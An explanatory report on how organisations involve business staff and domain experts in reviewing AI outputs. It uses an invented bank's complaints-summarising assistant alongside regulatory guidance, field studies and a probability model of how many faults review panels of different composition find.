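# Involving business staff and domain experts in reviewing AI outputs: how it is done and how reliable their judgements are

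## What do business staff review, and who asks them to?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often ask people who did not build a system to review what it produces. A hospital may have clinicians read draft notes before the notes enter the record, and a law firm may have its solicitors check a contract summary. Some reviewers are domain experts, who have professional knowledge of the task. Some work in the business unit, the part of the organisation that uses the system and bears the consequences, and many reviewers belong to both groups.

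Ordinary software testing can check whether a calculation is right, but two competent people can read the same AI-written summary and disagree about whether it leaves out something important. The organisation therefore depends on its reviewers' judgement, which depends on what they see and when.

### A bank and its complaints

This report uses the example of an invented bank that receives about 5,000 written complaints a month. An assistant that runs on a language model (software trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) briefly summarises each complaint and proposes a redress category: no redress, refund of charges, refund plus compensation, or referral to a specialist team. A complaints handler reads the summary and the proposed category, makes any changes needed, and sends the bank's decision to the customer.

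In one complaint, a customer writes that the bank charged her overdraft fees for three months. Halfway down the second page, she mentions that she phoned in the first month to say she had lost her job. The assistant's summary covers the fees but omits the phone call, and the proposed category is a refund of charges.

Four kinds of reviewer look at outputs like this one. None of them built the assistant.

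- Complaints handlers know how customers write, where the call records are, and what the bank has paid in similar cases.
- The product manager answers for the current account. She knows the fee terms and when they last changed, and she knows how many complaints a day the assistant has to get through to be worth its cost.
- The compliance officer knows what the regulator expects of the bank, including how it should treat customers in financial difficulty, and which records it may have to produce afterwards.
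- The lawyer knows when a sentence admits liability and which complaints could turn into claims.

### Outputs and outcomes

An AI output is what the system produces for one case, which here is the summary and the proposed category. An outcome is what happens later, such as the customer accepting the refund, or taking the complaint to an ombudsman who orders the bank to pay more.

The phrase "reviewing model outcomes" can mean judging a model's outputs or comparing them with what happened later. A compliance officer who reads fifty summaries against the original letters and marks the omissions is judging outputs. An analyst compares outputs with outcomes by counting how many of last year's proposed categories an ombudsman later overturned. The analyst needs a year of records, while the compliance officer can finish in an afternoon.

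Official guidance adds to the confusion because it seems to use "outcomes" in two senses. In April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies jointly issued guidance on model risk, the risk of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) uses "outcomes analysis" to mean comparing a model's outputs with "corresponding real-world outcomes". But an earlier passage describes business managers "affected by model outcomes" who ask questions when those outcomes are unexpected. There the word seems to mean the model's outputs.

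Outcomes are awkward to use as a test, although they do not depend on anyone's opinion of a summary. They arrive late, sometimes by a year or more. They can also mislead. If a customer accepts a refund without knowing that she could have claimed compensation, the case closes and looks like a success in the record. And if the handler changed the assistant's category before the letter went out, the outcome is evidence about the handler's decision, and nobody finds out what the assistant's choice would have led to.

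The summary has hardly any later outcome to check it against, so the missing phone call will go unnoticed unless somebody goes back to the letter. For generated text, having a person compare the output with its source is therefore often the most direct check that comes soon enough to be useful.

### Testing before release

Reviewers can judge outputs at three points: before the system goes live, while it is in use, and some time afterwards.

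Before release, the bank runs the assistant on old complaints and gives the results to its reviewers. Conditions for review are good at this stage because the files are complete, no customer is waiting, and the bank can have several people judge the same output, which it will rarely do once the assistant is live. It can also choose hard cases, such as long letters with the important fact on the second page.

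When the assistant is tested on old complaints, a match with last year's decision shows only that it would have done what the handler did, and the handler may have been wrong. Old complaints also don't cover next year's fee change or a new kind of fraud. And the test can't show how handlers will behave at four in the afternoon with thirty cases left and a proposed category already on the screen.

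The system may also change after reviewers approve it, and their approval covers only the version they reviewed. In *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the law firm Steptoe reports a US regulator's view that validating a system at a single point in time may not be enough if its outputs vary from run to run, or if a vendor's update or a reworded instruction changes its behaviour.

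### Approval of each item in use

Once the assistant is live, a handler reads every summary and category before the bank acts on them. Review at this point can protect the individual customer from loss. The handler has the live file and can listen to the recorded call or ring the customer. If she spots the omission, the customer gets the right decision.

The handler cannot see patterns across queues, so one missing fact in a day's work looks like a slip, even when the same kind of fact is missing from thirty handlers' queues because of a defect in the assistant. The bank can detect such a defect only if it records each correction and somebody adds them up. Even then the records are ambiguous, because an unchanged output may have been right or may not have been read. The handler also sees the proposal before forming her own view, which exposes her to automation bias, the tendency to follow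 an automated output and discount evidence against it.

### Later inspection of a sample

Some weeks later the compliance officer draws 100 closed cases at random and reads them in full. She can estimate how often the assistant makes errors, compare this quarter with the last, and look at any outcomes known by then. She can also separate the assistant's errors from the handler's, but only if the bank kept the assistant's original text as well as the version the handler sent.

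Her random sample of 100 summaries is likely to reveal common errors but miss rare ones. If the assistant omits something material from 3% of its summaries, the chance that her sample contains none of them is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. If an error affects one summary in a thousand, the chance of missing it is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%, even though at 5,000 complaints a month it would affect about five customers every month. Both probabilities assume that she recognises every error she sees, which is optimistic.

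By this stage the bank has already written to the customers, so it can only repair the effects of any errors. If the sample contains a faulty case, the bank has to search for others. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), US examiners may look at whether a bank has identified everyone affected by an error, assessed the harm to each person, and had someone independent verify that the repair is complete.

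### What NIST recommends

An organisation may set up such reviews for its own reasons. It may also do so because a public body recommends or requires them.

The most general recommendations come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and a companion Playbook suggests actions for each numbered item in the framework. The items on review are in *Measure*, the Playbook's section on measurement.

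Under MEASURE 1.3, NIST wants regular assessments to involve internal experts "who did not serve as front-line developers for the system", independent assessors, or both. Organisations consult domain experts, users and affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a bank that tolerates a lot of risk could consult its complaints handlers very little and still follow the wording. NIST's suggested actions go further and include separate testing teams, trials of prototypes with end users "early and continuously", and a check on whether the people who test and oversee the system have enough independence, standing and resources to do it.

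NIST gives its reasoning in MEASURE 4. Technical testers may struggle to judge a system's effects in the setting where people use it, and NIST holds that end users and others affected by the output often describe the risks best. It therefore suggests that organisations collect feedback where users can voice doubts openly, and that specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and systems) design the collection to control for both interviewers' and users' biases. Organisations should collect both favourable and unfavourable feedback, measure how often people override the system, and document whether performance measurably improved or declined after the consultation. A feedback button would not be enough at the invented bank, where someone would also have to count how often handlers change the category, ask them why, and check whether the next version did any better.

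NIST's *Appendix A* to the framework also sets out who does what. It includes domain experts, compliance experts and people who use a system's output among those who regularly assess the system in operation. Testing continues throughout a system's life, from checking assumptions at the design stage to tracking reported errors in use. The appendix lists product managers under design. This matters for the bank because if its product manager had written the assistant's requirements, she would be reviewing her own work.

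NIST is revising the framework, partly, it says, because of the July 2025 AI Action Plan. In that plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The Playbook will be revised afterwards. A suggestion under MEASURE 1.3 about demographically diverse internal teams seems likely to be removed, but the request for experts from outside the development team has no obvious connection with the listed topics.

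### What US bank regulators expect

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and other banking agencies issued guidance SR 26-2, replacing SR 11-7, which had been in force since 2011. The agencies say that input from model users brings "business context and practical insights" to development, and that users may also help developers test. They add that managers who question a surprising result improve both the model and the bank's understanding of it. Validation, the assessment of whether a model performs as expected, generally comes before first use, with monitoring afterwards. If an urgent need forces a bank to use a model before validating it, the agencies regard it as sound practice to tell those concerned about the model's limitations and to consider controls such as limits on its use.

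The agencies' central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence in the organisation to bring about change.

Few business reviewers have all of these. The bank's handlers know complaints better than anyone, but one who thinks the assistant should not touch hardship cases has little power to stop it. The product manager has the influence, but her costs depend on the assistant. The compliance officer probably comes closest, although the agencies also stress technical knowledge and modelling expertise, which she may lack. Under SR 26-2, business staff therefore mostly contribute information, and somebody else may have to provide the formal challenge.

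The guidance is also softer and narrower than its subject suggests. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. They leave out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, on the ground that both are new and changing quickly. The complaints assistant is generative, so SR 26-2 does not cover it. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a coming request for information on banks' use of such systems. (The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.)

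The OCC addressed part of that gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin that introduces a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, so a simple program that can start payments may need closer human oversight than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By that logic, the complaints assistant presents a moderate risk while a handler decides each case, and a larger one if the bank lets it pay refunds unaided.

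Steptoe reports that examiners may consider whether the people responsible for oversight have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), which relies on an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr, says that a person who merely clicks "approve" does not count as real oversight. The framework creates no new duties for banks, but it indicates what examiners might ask. Regulators had begun asking such questions before it came out. In October 2026, a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), described US regulators asking banks whether humans remain involved in key decisions.

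### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

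Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but legislators have postponed them. They would probably not apply to the invented bank anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not handling complaints.

NIST, the US agencies and the EU legislators all specify who should take part in review and what powers those people should have. But MEASURE 1.3 and MEASURE 4, SR 26-2 and the two EU articles contain no figures on how often a competent, independent and properly authorised reviewer notices that a summary has left out a phone call. The US agencies come closest to addressing this when they say that, where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, a comparison with real outcomes helps to evaluate that judgement. They mean the experts who shape a model, but the same check would apply to the people who review its outputs.

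## How do organisations bring domain staff into the review?

NIST and the US banking agencies describe who should review a system, but they leave each organisation to find those people, pay for their time and give them a task they can manage. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at a private US university that had to do all three in the summer of 2025. For this ethnography, a researcher joined the team and recorded its daily work.

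### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

The university's teaching and learning centre employs consultants who advise lecturers on classroom problems, and it wanted a chatbot that could give similar advice. A project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer built it. A teaching scholar at the centre set the requirements, and the domain experts were mostly the centre's consultants. Szymanski spent 70.8 hours observing over 12 weeks. She attended the daily meetings and read the team's messages, and towards the end she interviewed the developers, the scholar and some of the experts.

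The team first needed examples of good advice to train the chatbot and to compare its answers with. It decided against recording the centre's daily consultations because that would have required consent and might have discouraged lecturers from coming. It then recorded a few staged consultations with four participants, but the transcripts were full of fillers and very short replies, took too long to clean, and did not read like chatbot conversations.

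The third attempt worked better. The developers built a second chatbot to simulate a lecturer with a problem, and 18 experts typed the replies they would have given. The experts were paid hourly, worked when it suited them, and produced over 130 dialogues, or about seven each. They were supplying reference answers that could later be used to judge the real chatbot, not yet reviewing its output. The team found the dialogues useful for evaluation but too few for training, so it generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them. Nobody checked the synthetic dialogues directly, for lack of time.

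The developers then drafted a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring the chatbot's answers, from online guides to good practice, but found it too generic. They planned to leave most of the scoring to an AI judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs. To improve the criteria, they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, for a total of nine hours of expert time, not counting preparation.

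Each workshop began with an explanation of the project and the AI judge. The experts then read the draft rubric and edited it in a shared document. Next, they compared some of the chatbot's answers with the AI judge's scores and pointed out where they disagreed, before trying the chatbot themselves. The workshops made the criteria more descriptive but hardly changed their structure. Szymanski and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the experts could not see how a new wording altered the scores, so they kept to small edits.

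### How the scoring passed to the developers

The team then asked experts to score the chatbot's answers using the rubric. For each conversation, an expert had to read the whole text, decide which criteria applied, give ratings and justify them. This quickly proved too tedious, so the developers took over. They were easier to reach and reasoned that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They also adjusted the AI judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' assessments and their own.

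Having the chatbot's developers score its answers was understandable with a team of three and one summer, but it meant the scoring was not independent. The developers had reason to want the chatbot to do well, and they knew which weaknesses they had just tried to fix. NIST recommends involving assessors who were not front-line developers, so relying on the developers alone would not meet its recommendation.

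The handover also lost some of the experts' knowledge, because the rubric contained only what they could put into words in 90 minutes. Suppose the invented bank holds a similar workshop with its complaints handlers, and a developer then scores 200 summaries on whether they mention every sign of financial difficulty. She will probably notice if a summary leaves out a lost job. But if a customer mentions moving back in with their parents, the developer may see only a change of address where a handler would recognise a possible sign of money trouble. Szymanski and colleagues give no figures for how closely the developers' scores matched the experts', so the size of the loss at the university is unknown.

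The developers also decided which criteria mattered. The technical lead said that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, it was perhaps not important, and the team would try another. The team was comparing its chatbot with a standard GPT model, and a criterion on which both score perfectly doesn't help with that comparison. But it may still matter a great deal for deciding whether a system is fit for use. If none of the bank's test summaries admits liability, that criterion doesn't show the developers which version is better. The lawyer would still want to keep it, because the next version's summaries might admit liability.

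The study covered one small team, with experts from one institution, and the observation ended before the chatbot was in use. It shows how a handover can happen and what reasons people gave at the time, but not how common such handovers are. Direct observation was useful because developers interviewed a year later could truthfully have said that domain experts had evaluated the chatbot, without mentioning the handover.

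### What experts want, and what wears them out

The experts' reasons for taking part included curiosity about AI, trust in the university, the pay, and having the time. One wanted to be able to recommend the tool to lecturers and say she knew its designers. Another was glad to be included as a sceptic. The experts also said they would have been less comfortable contributing to a commercial project. The bank probably can't count on the same goodwill, because it is a commercial organisation and a manager there might simply assign handlers to review work.

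The simulator tired people quickly. One expert completed two or three dialogues in a sitting of 15 or 20 minutes before the problems began to repeat. At that pace, all 130 dialogues would have taken between 11 and 22 hours, which is not much for 18 people. The repetition seems to have been a bigger problem than the hours. Typing was also a strain, and the same expert suggested speech instead. To stay interested, this expert picked the more unusual problems, which is sensible but leaves ordinary cases under-represented. The same would happen at the bank if handlers could choose which complaints to review.

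Experts in the workshops were supposed to improve the criteria that an AI judge used to score a chatbot, but several kept slipping back into thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot. One said it took a while to work out "what we were actually evaluating". Experts asked for the criteria in advance, more time to relate them to their own work, and a way to change the wording and see the new scores immediately. A compliance officer can say what is wrong with a summary without this preparation, but would probably need it to repair an AI judge's instructions.

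Some experts also worried about giving away their expertise. One described handing "all my tips and tricks" to a simulator that could, in effect, take over the job. Most were confident that a chatbot could not replace them, because lecturers come to them with sensitive problems and rely on their discretion.

Complaints handlers may feel less secure in their jobs. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which service operations (including customer care) was one of the two functions where respondents most often expected AI to reduce staff over the next year. Respondents have overestimated such cuts before. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Even so, a handler who believes the forecast has a reason to keep her best knowledge out of the rubric.

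Szymanski and colleagues recommend that organisations tell experts, before they start, whether their contributions will be used for training, evaluation or the live system. They also suggest recognition beyond an hourly wage, such as acknowledgement, authorship or shared rights in what the system later produces. Authorship makes sense in a university, but the bank might more realistically set aside time for review work and tell handlers plainly what will happen to their corrections.

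### What practitioners in industry report

Other organisations use a wider range of methods. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from February to May 2025 with 19 practitioners who worked on products based on existing language models, in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Their employers ranged from firms with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. Seventeen practitioners described collecting user feedback and 15 described evaluation by domain experts. Thirteen held sessions to agree on what they were evaluating, and 12 began with informal "vibe checks".

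Designers and developers usually do informal checks themselves, trying the system and judging whether the output feels right. These checks can be systematic, though they still involve no outside reviewer. One practitioner working on a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, considered whether each reply sounded like a real person speaking, and entered a mark in a large spreadsheet.

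Teams involved experts in evaluation in many ways. In one company, lawyers checked legal accuracy. In another, the team interviewed interior designers, held workshops with them, and later had them score outputs on a platform that an intern had built. Some teams had two or three people review the system's answers together. Others brought an expert into the team temporarily to help decide how to evaluate, or asked people to look for requests that the system could not handle. Practitioners tended to consult their experts repeatedly as the product changed.

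The most common form of user feedback was thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or a star rating, but several practitioners doubted its value. One who worked on legal research pointed out that the product could go wrong in very specific ways and that a thumbs-down did not show which. Some teams added a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction. Others watched people use the product and asked them to think aloud. In one test of a voice interface, the technical staff considered the system's behaviour a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the system had done exactly what she wanted.

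Organisations hold the agreement sessions because colleagues use the same words for different things. In one company, designers and product managers were talking about users' experience while the AI engineers meant something else. They settled on measuring "groundedness", whether an answer has support in the customer's documents, largely because the product managers could understand it and people objected to it least. The bank has reason to be wary of that compromise, because groundedness doesn't detect omissions. A summary that covers the overdraft fees but omits the phone call is still grounded, since every statement in it comes from the customer's letter.

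Time and money limited how far organisations could involve experts and internal testers. Practitioners said that specialised experts were expensive to recruit, and one reported that internal testers found the work boring and time-consuming. Ten practitioners described having to argue for resources. One of them said early user studies mattered only insofar as they helped the project compete for funding inside the company.

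The figure of 15 out of 19 does not mean that four-fifths of companies consult experts, because the interviewers found participants through professional networks, social media and conferences, which probably favours people who already care about evaluation. The practitioners were also describing their own work, and most of them were building the products. We do not know how the lawyers and interior designers would have described the same sessions. "Expert evaluation" could mean a weekly meeting or one afternoon with a lawyer, and the university team would have counted as using it even though its experts had stopped scoring. Many of the practitioners also found it difficult to act on the reviews.

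*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar et al., 2025), an earlier study at Microsoft, suggests that greater resources had not solved the problem. It drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. According to van der Maden and colleagues' summary, only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, 46.5% reported choosing their metrics ad hoc, and teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing. Surveys rarely measure effort that precisely, so it is safer to conclude from the last figure only that manual testing was very common. Because the study covers one company and takes an engineering perspective, it is better evidence of developers' habits than of how business staff take part.

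### How much output do staff check before use?

McKinsey's *The state of AI* reports a July 2024 survey of 1,491 people in 101 countries. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees review all the content it creates before anyone uses it, for example before a customer sees a chatbot's response. A similar share (30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) said that staff check 20% or less. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely to say that staff review everything.

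The wording covers any employee, so the developer who built the system would count, and so would a handler who approves a summary without opening the letter. Each answer is also one person's impression of a whole organisation, and a manager in a large company may know little about what happens in other departments.

Reviewing every output carefully takes a lot of staff time. If a handler needs six minutes to compare a summary with a complaint, the bank's 5,000 complaints a month take 500 hours, which is more than three full-time jobs. Some of the 27% may well do this, particularly where there are few outputs or professionals would have read the documents anyway. Others probably require somebody to look at each output but are much less sure how carefully people look.

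McKinsey's later surveys asked about policy, whereas the 2024 figure is about how much output staff check, so comparing them would not reveal a trend. According to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*, the 2025 edition covered whether organisations had defined processes to determine how and when outputs need human validation. The 2026 edition, with 1,719 respondents, used the statement "We have determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". An organisation could agree with this after deciding that a person should check one output in a hundred.

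Tinkoff and colleagues found that "high performers" were more likely than other organisations to have such a policy. These are companies that attribute at least 5% of their operating profit to AI and report significant value from it. The survey included only 92 of them, compared with 1,429 others. The two groups also differed in budget, leadership and many other ways, so the survey can't show that human review made the high performers more successful.

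### Choosing between forms of involvement

An organisation with limited expert hours has to decide how to use them. Neither field study compared methods under controlled conditions, so the table combines what the two studies describe with what seems to follow from how each method works.

| Form | Cost | What it yields | Who is easily left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | A few hours per expert, plus preparation | Criteria and the reasons behind them, but few judged outputs | Staff who cannot leave their queue, and people who say little in groups |
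| Scoring session | Grows with every output, and reviewers tire | Scores that the organisation can count and compare | Busy experts, and those who give up |
| Embedded expert | Weeks or months of one specialist's time | Quick explanations of why an output is wrong | Colleagues who would have judged differently |
| Red-teaming session, in which people try to make the system fail | Some hours from people with good ideas about where it might break | Examples of serious failures, but no error rate, because testers pick difficult cases | Ordinary users with ordinary requests |
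| In-product feedback | Very little per response, though somebody must read it | Many reactions from real use, with little explanation | People who never click, and people who never see the output |

At the bank, in-product feedback would miss the most important person, the customer, though it seems to take little effort to collect. She does not see the assistant's summary. If she did, she would know immediately that her phone call was missing. A handler who sees the summary but does not notice the omission may well press thumbs-up.

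An experienced handler embedded in the development team for three months can explain within minutes why a lost job matters and where to find the call record. But by the end she will have helped to shape the assistant, and she may judge it more kindly than her former colleagues would. The team may also come to treat her opinion as that of all handlers. Having one person decide is convenient, but it is risky when handlers disagree.

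Who picks the participants matters a lot in workshops and scoring sessions. A team leader under pressure will send whoever is easiest to spare from the queue, or a colleague who already likes the assistant. The bank may most need to hear from the part-time handler who deals with most of the hardship cases, but that person may also be the hardest to release for an afternoon.

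## Do reviewers from different roles find different problems?

Suppose the bank can spare four people to read the assistant's summaries. It could send four complaints handlers, or two handlers and two lawyers. Four people find more faults than one, whatever their jobs, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence that people in different roles notice different faults. The second claim is plausible and is the usual argument for the mixed panel, but it is easily confused with the first.

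### What experts, lay users and language models look for

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria that different people would use to judge AI answers, but not the faults they would find. Ten domain experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers), ten lay users and five language models wrote criteria. The lay users had been to a dietitian or had help with their maths.

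Each person worked through three scenarios, such as dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease or a hint for a pupil stuck halfway through an equation. They spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the request alone. Then they read three AI answers and spent about fifteen minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones. The language models went through the same two stages.

The dietitians drew on knowledge that was not in the request. One wanted any recommended cereal to provide less than 20% of the daily value for added sugars and at least 10% for fibre. Lay users asked for plain language, clear headings and food they could afford. The language models mostly turned the request into a checklist, with items such as whether the answer states the quadratic formula correctly.

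Some of the gaps between roles were large. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions, and the lay users wrote none. Lay users also wrote nothing about the safety of a diet, before or after seeing the answers. They did average 1.8 criteria on visual formatting at the start, while the dietitians had none until they had read the answers. In maths, however, experts and lay users shared the same most common theme, whether the answer explained its reasoning, and both groups averaged 5.6 criteria on it.

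Reviewers in different roles can also set contradictory requirements. One dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", while a language model produced a requirement that they explain how the index relates to refined grains. If the bank mixes its panel, it can expect some disputes of this kind along with the wider coverage.

After reading the answers, all three groups began writing criteria about features they had just seen, so their lists became more alike. This is a form of criteria drift, a change in reviewers' standards caused by seeing more outputs. A mixed panel may therefore lose some of its variety if it starts by reading outputs. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria first.

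The averages are rough because there were only five people for each role and subject. The language models date from 2024 and had minimal instructions, so current ones might write less generic criteria. More seriously for the bank, the researchers did not test whether anyone's criteria led to better scoring, and a lawyer who writes "must not admit liability" could still miss a sentence that admits it.

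### People in the same role also find different problems

Usability researchers, who study how easily people can use a product, have found that evaluators of the same product report lists of problems that overlap surprisingly little. They call this the evaluator effect.

*The evaluator effect in usability studies*, by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, reports an early experiment in which four evaluators separately analysed the same four videos of people using a system. Together they detected 93 problems. Only 20% of these were detected by all four evaluators, and 46% were detected by just one.

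*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003; first published in 2001) reviewed eleven studies and found that the average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Disagreement occurred among experienced evaluators as well as novices, extended to severe problems, and persisted under strict procedures. Hertzum and Jacobsen attributed this partly to vague criteria, under which almost anything could count as a problem.

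Agreement here means the number of problems that two evaluators both report, divided by the number that at least one of them reports. If two teams list 100 different problems between them and share two, their agreement is 2%. *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collects 33 such figures, with a median of 27%. Many of the evaluators had watched different users or set different tasks, which produces different lists. Where they had watched the same users, the median was 59%. The figures also depend on how researchers decide that two descriptions refer to the same problem, and the paper found only one study that explained how it did this.

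Reviewers who watch the same users can still report different problems. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, gave recorded sessions to 19 experienced professionals in groups of nine and ten. On average, each professional reported about a third of all the problems their group reported. The share rose to 40% to 50% for problems that at least one person in the group considered critical or serious.

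These results are weak evidence for mixed panels, because the evaluators were mostly doing the same job. Overlap can be low because equally skilled reviewers miss different faults by chance. Suppose two such reviewers each notice any given fault with probability p, independently of each other. They share p² of the faults and together find 2p − p², so their expected agreement is p / (2 − p). If each finds 43% of the faults, their agreement is about 27%, which is Sauro's median. The evaluator effect is a good reason to have more than one reviewer, but it is little help in deciding which departments they should come from.

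### How many faults does a panel find?

The same reasoning gives a formula for larger panels. If one reviewer finds a fault with probability p, the chance of missing it is 1 − p. The chance that n independent reviewers all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the expected share of faults that the panel finds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each reviewer finds 30% of the faults, three together find about 66% and five about 83%. Each additional reviewer finds fewer new faults than the one before, because others have already found more of the faults they notice.

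Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this formula to eleven studies, and it matched most of them closely. The fitted value of p averaged 31% but ranged from 12% to 58%, so an organisation can't assume that a figure from somebody else's product applies to its own.

The formula makes several assumptions:

- Reviewers work independently. This fails if they discuss the cases first, or if the same smoothly written summary misleads all of them.
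- All reviewers are equally good. Nielsen and Landauer report that people who found many problems in one study tended to find many in another.
- All faults are equally easy to find. In practice, everyone sees the obvious ones and the subtle ones stay hidden, so an average value of p makes a large panel look better than it is.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which a reviewer rejects a correct output. If four reviewers each independently reject 5% of correct summaries, about 19% of those summaries will receive at least one rejection.

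In one of the eleven studies, three groups of evaluators reviewed a telephone service for transferring money between bank accounts. On average, a single person without special training found 22% of the known problems, a usability specialist found 41%, and a usability specialist who also specialised in that kind of interface found 60%. According to the formula, it would take four untrained people to do as well as one of these double specialists. But these percentages do not show whether the groups found different problems, because the specialists may have found everything the others did and more.

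Knowing the work may not make someone a more thorough reviewer. *Usability Inspection* (Følstad, Anda and Sjøberg, 2008) compared 15 experts in a line of work with 12 usability experts. The two groups' findings were equally valid when checked against tests with users, but the work experts were less thorough, and it took about two of them to match one usability expert. However, the task was to find usability problems, which is the usability experts' own field. Handlers looking for a missing hardship call might do much better.

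### Four handlers or a mixed panel?

To see how much a difference between roles would help, assume that the assistant's faults are either practical, such as the missing phone call, or legal, such as a sentence that admits liability. Each handler spots half of the practical faults and 5% of the legal ones, and these rates are reversed for each lawyer. The reviewers all work independently.

Suppose each handler has a 50% chance of finding a practical fault and a 5% chance of finding a legal one, each lawyer has the reverse, and reviewers find faults independently. The chance that four handlers all miss a fault is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, if it is practical and 0.95⁴, or about 81%, if it is legal. If there are equally many faults of each kind, the four handlers find about 56% of the total. With two handlers and two lawyers, the chance that everyone misses a fault of either kind is 0.5² × 0.95², or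 about 23%, so that panel finds about 77%.

| Panel | Practical faults found | Legal faults found | All faults, if half are legal | All faults, if one in ten is legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four handlers | 94% | 19% | 56% | 86% |
| Three handlers, one lawyer | 88% | 57% | 73% | 85% |
| Two handlers, two lawyers | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

The first lawyer raises the total from 56% to 73%, and the second adds only four percentage points. Since lawyers are expensive, the bank might well use only one.

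The last column shows that if only one fault in ten is legal, four handlers find more faults than two handlers and two lawyers. The even split finds more only when over about 22% of the faults are legal. But a total count gives every fault equal weight, and one admission of liability may cost the bank more than a dozen clumsy summaries. Replacing one of the four handlers with a lawyer lowers the share of all faults found by one percentage point and triples the chance of finding a legal fault.

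In this example, using an average also overstates how many faults a group will find. A handler finds 27.5% of all faults when the two kinds are equally common. If the bank put that figure into the formula, it would expect four handlers to find 72%. They actually find 56%, because they mostly find the same practical faults.

This depends on the invented figures of 50% and 5%. If lawyers and handlers were equally good at finding each kind of fault, the mixed panel would have no advantage. The bank could estimate the real figures by planting known faults in old summaries and seeing who finds them.

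### When the difference in roles is only a label

Software engineers have tested a similar assumption. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads a document from an assigned point of view, such as that of a user, a designer or a tester. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, divided 30 graduate students among these three perspectives. Each student looked for defects in one of two requirements documents, which describe what a planned system should do. The document for a cash machine contained 29 known defects, and the one for a parking garage contained 30.

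Students reading from different perspectives did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how quickly they found them, or which ones they found. The students found 24 defects in the parking garage document, and ten of these were each found by at least one student from every perspective. A defect that was easy to see from one perspective was generally easy to see from the others.

With five students for each perspective and document, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. A simulation by Regnell and colleagues suggested that 30 reviewers were enough to detect relatively small differences, but it used ten reviewers for each perspective. An earlier experiment at Kaiserslautern, which they summarise, also found no significant difference between perspectives across five classes of defect. In several other experiments, people detected more defects when instructed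 to read from a perspective than when they read in their usual way. That benefit may have come from reading more actively, so it doesn't show that the perspectives complemented one another.

This is good evidence that assigning reviewers different roles does not lead them to find different problems. It is weaker evidence about real professions, because a student told to read as a tester lacks a tester's experience. Similarly, the bank's lawyer knows things that a handler told to "think like a lawyer" does not, so the bank should not expect much from asking four handlers to review in four different roles.

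A mixed panel can still miss faults. In the experiment, fifteen students read each document, five from each perspective, but five defects in one document and six in the other were missed by all fifteen. At the bank, if a customer's disability is recorded only in a branch's paper file, reviewers without that file will not notice that a summary omits it. If a fifth of all faults are undetectable for this reason, the even panel finds 62% of the total instead of 77%. Giving the reviewers the missing file would help more than adding reviewers from another department.

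### Does reviewers' demographic background matter?

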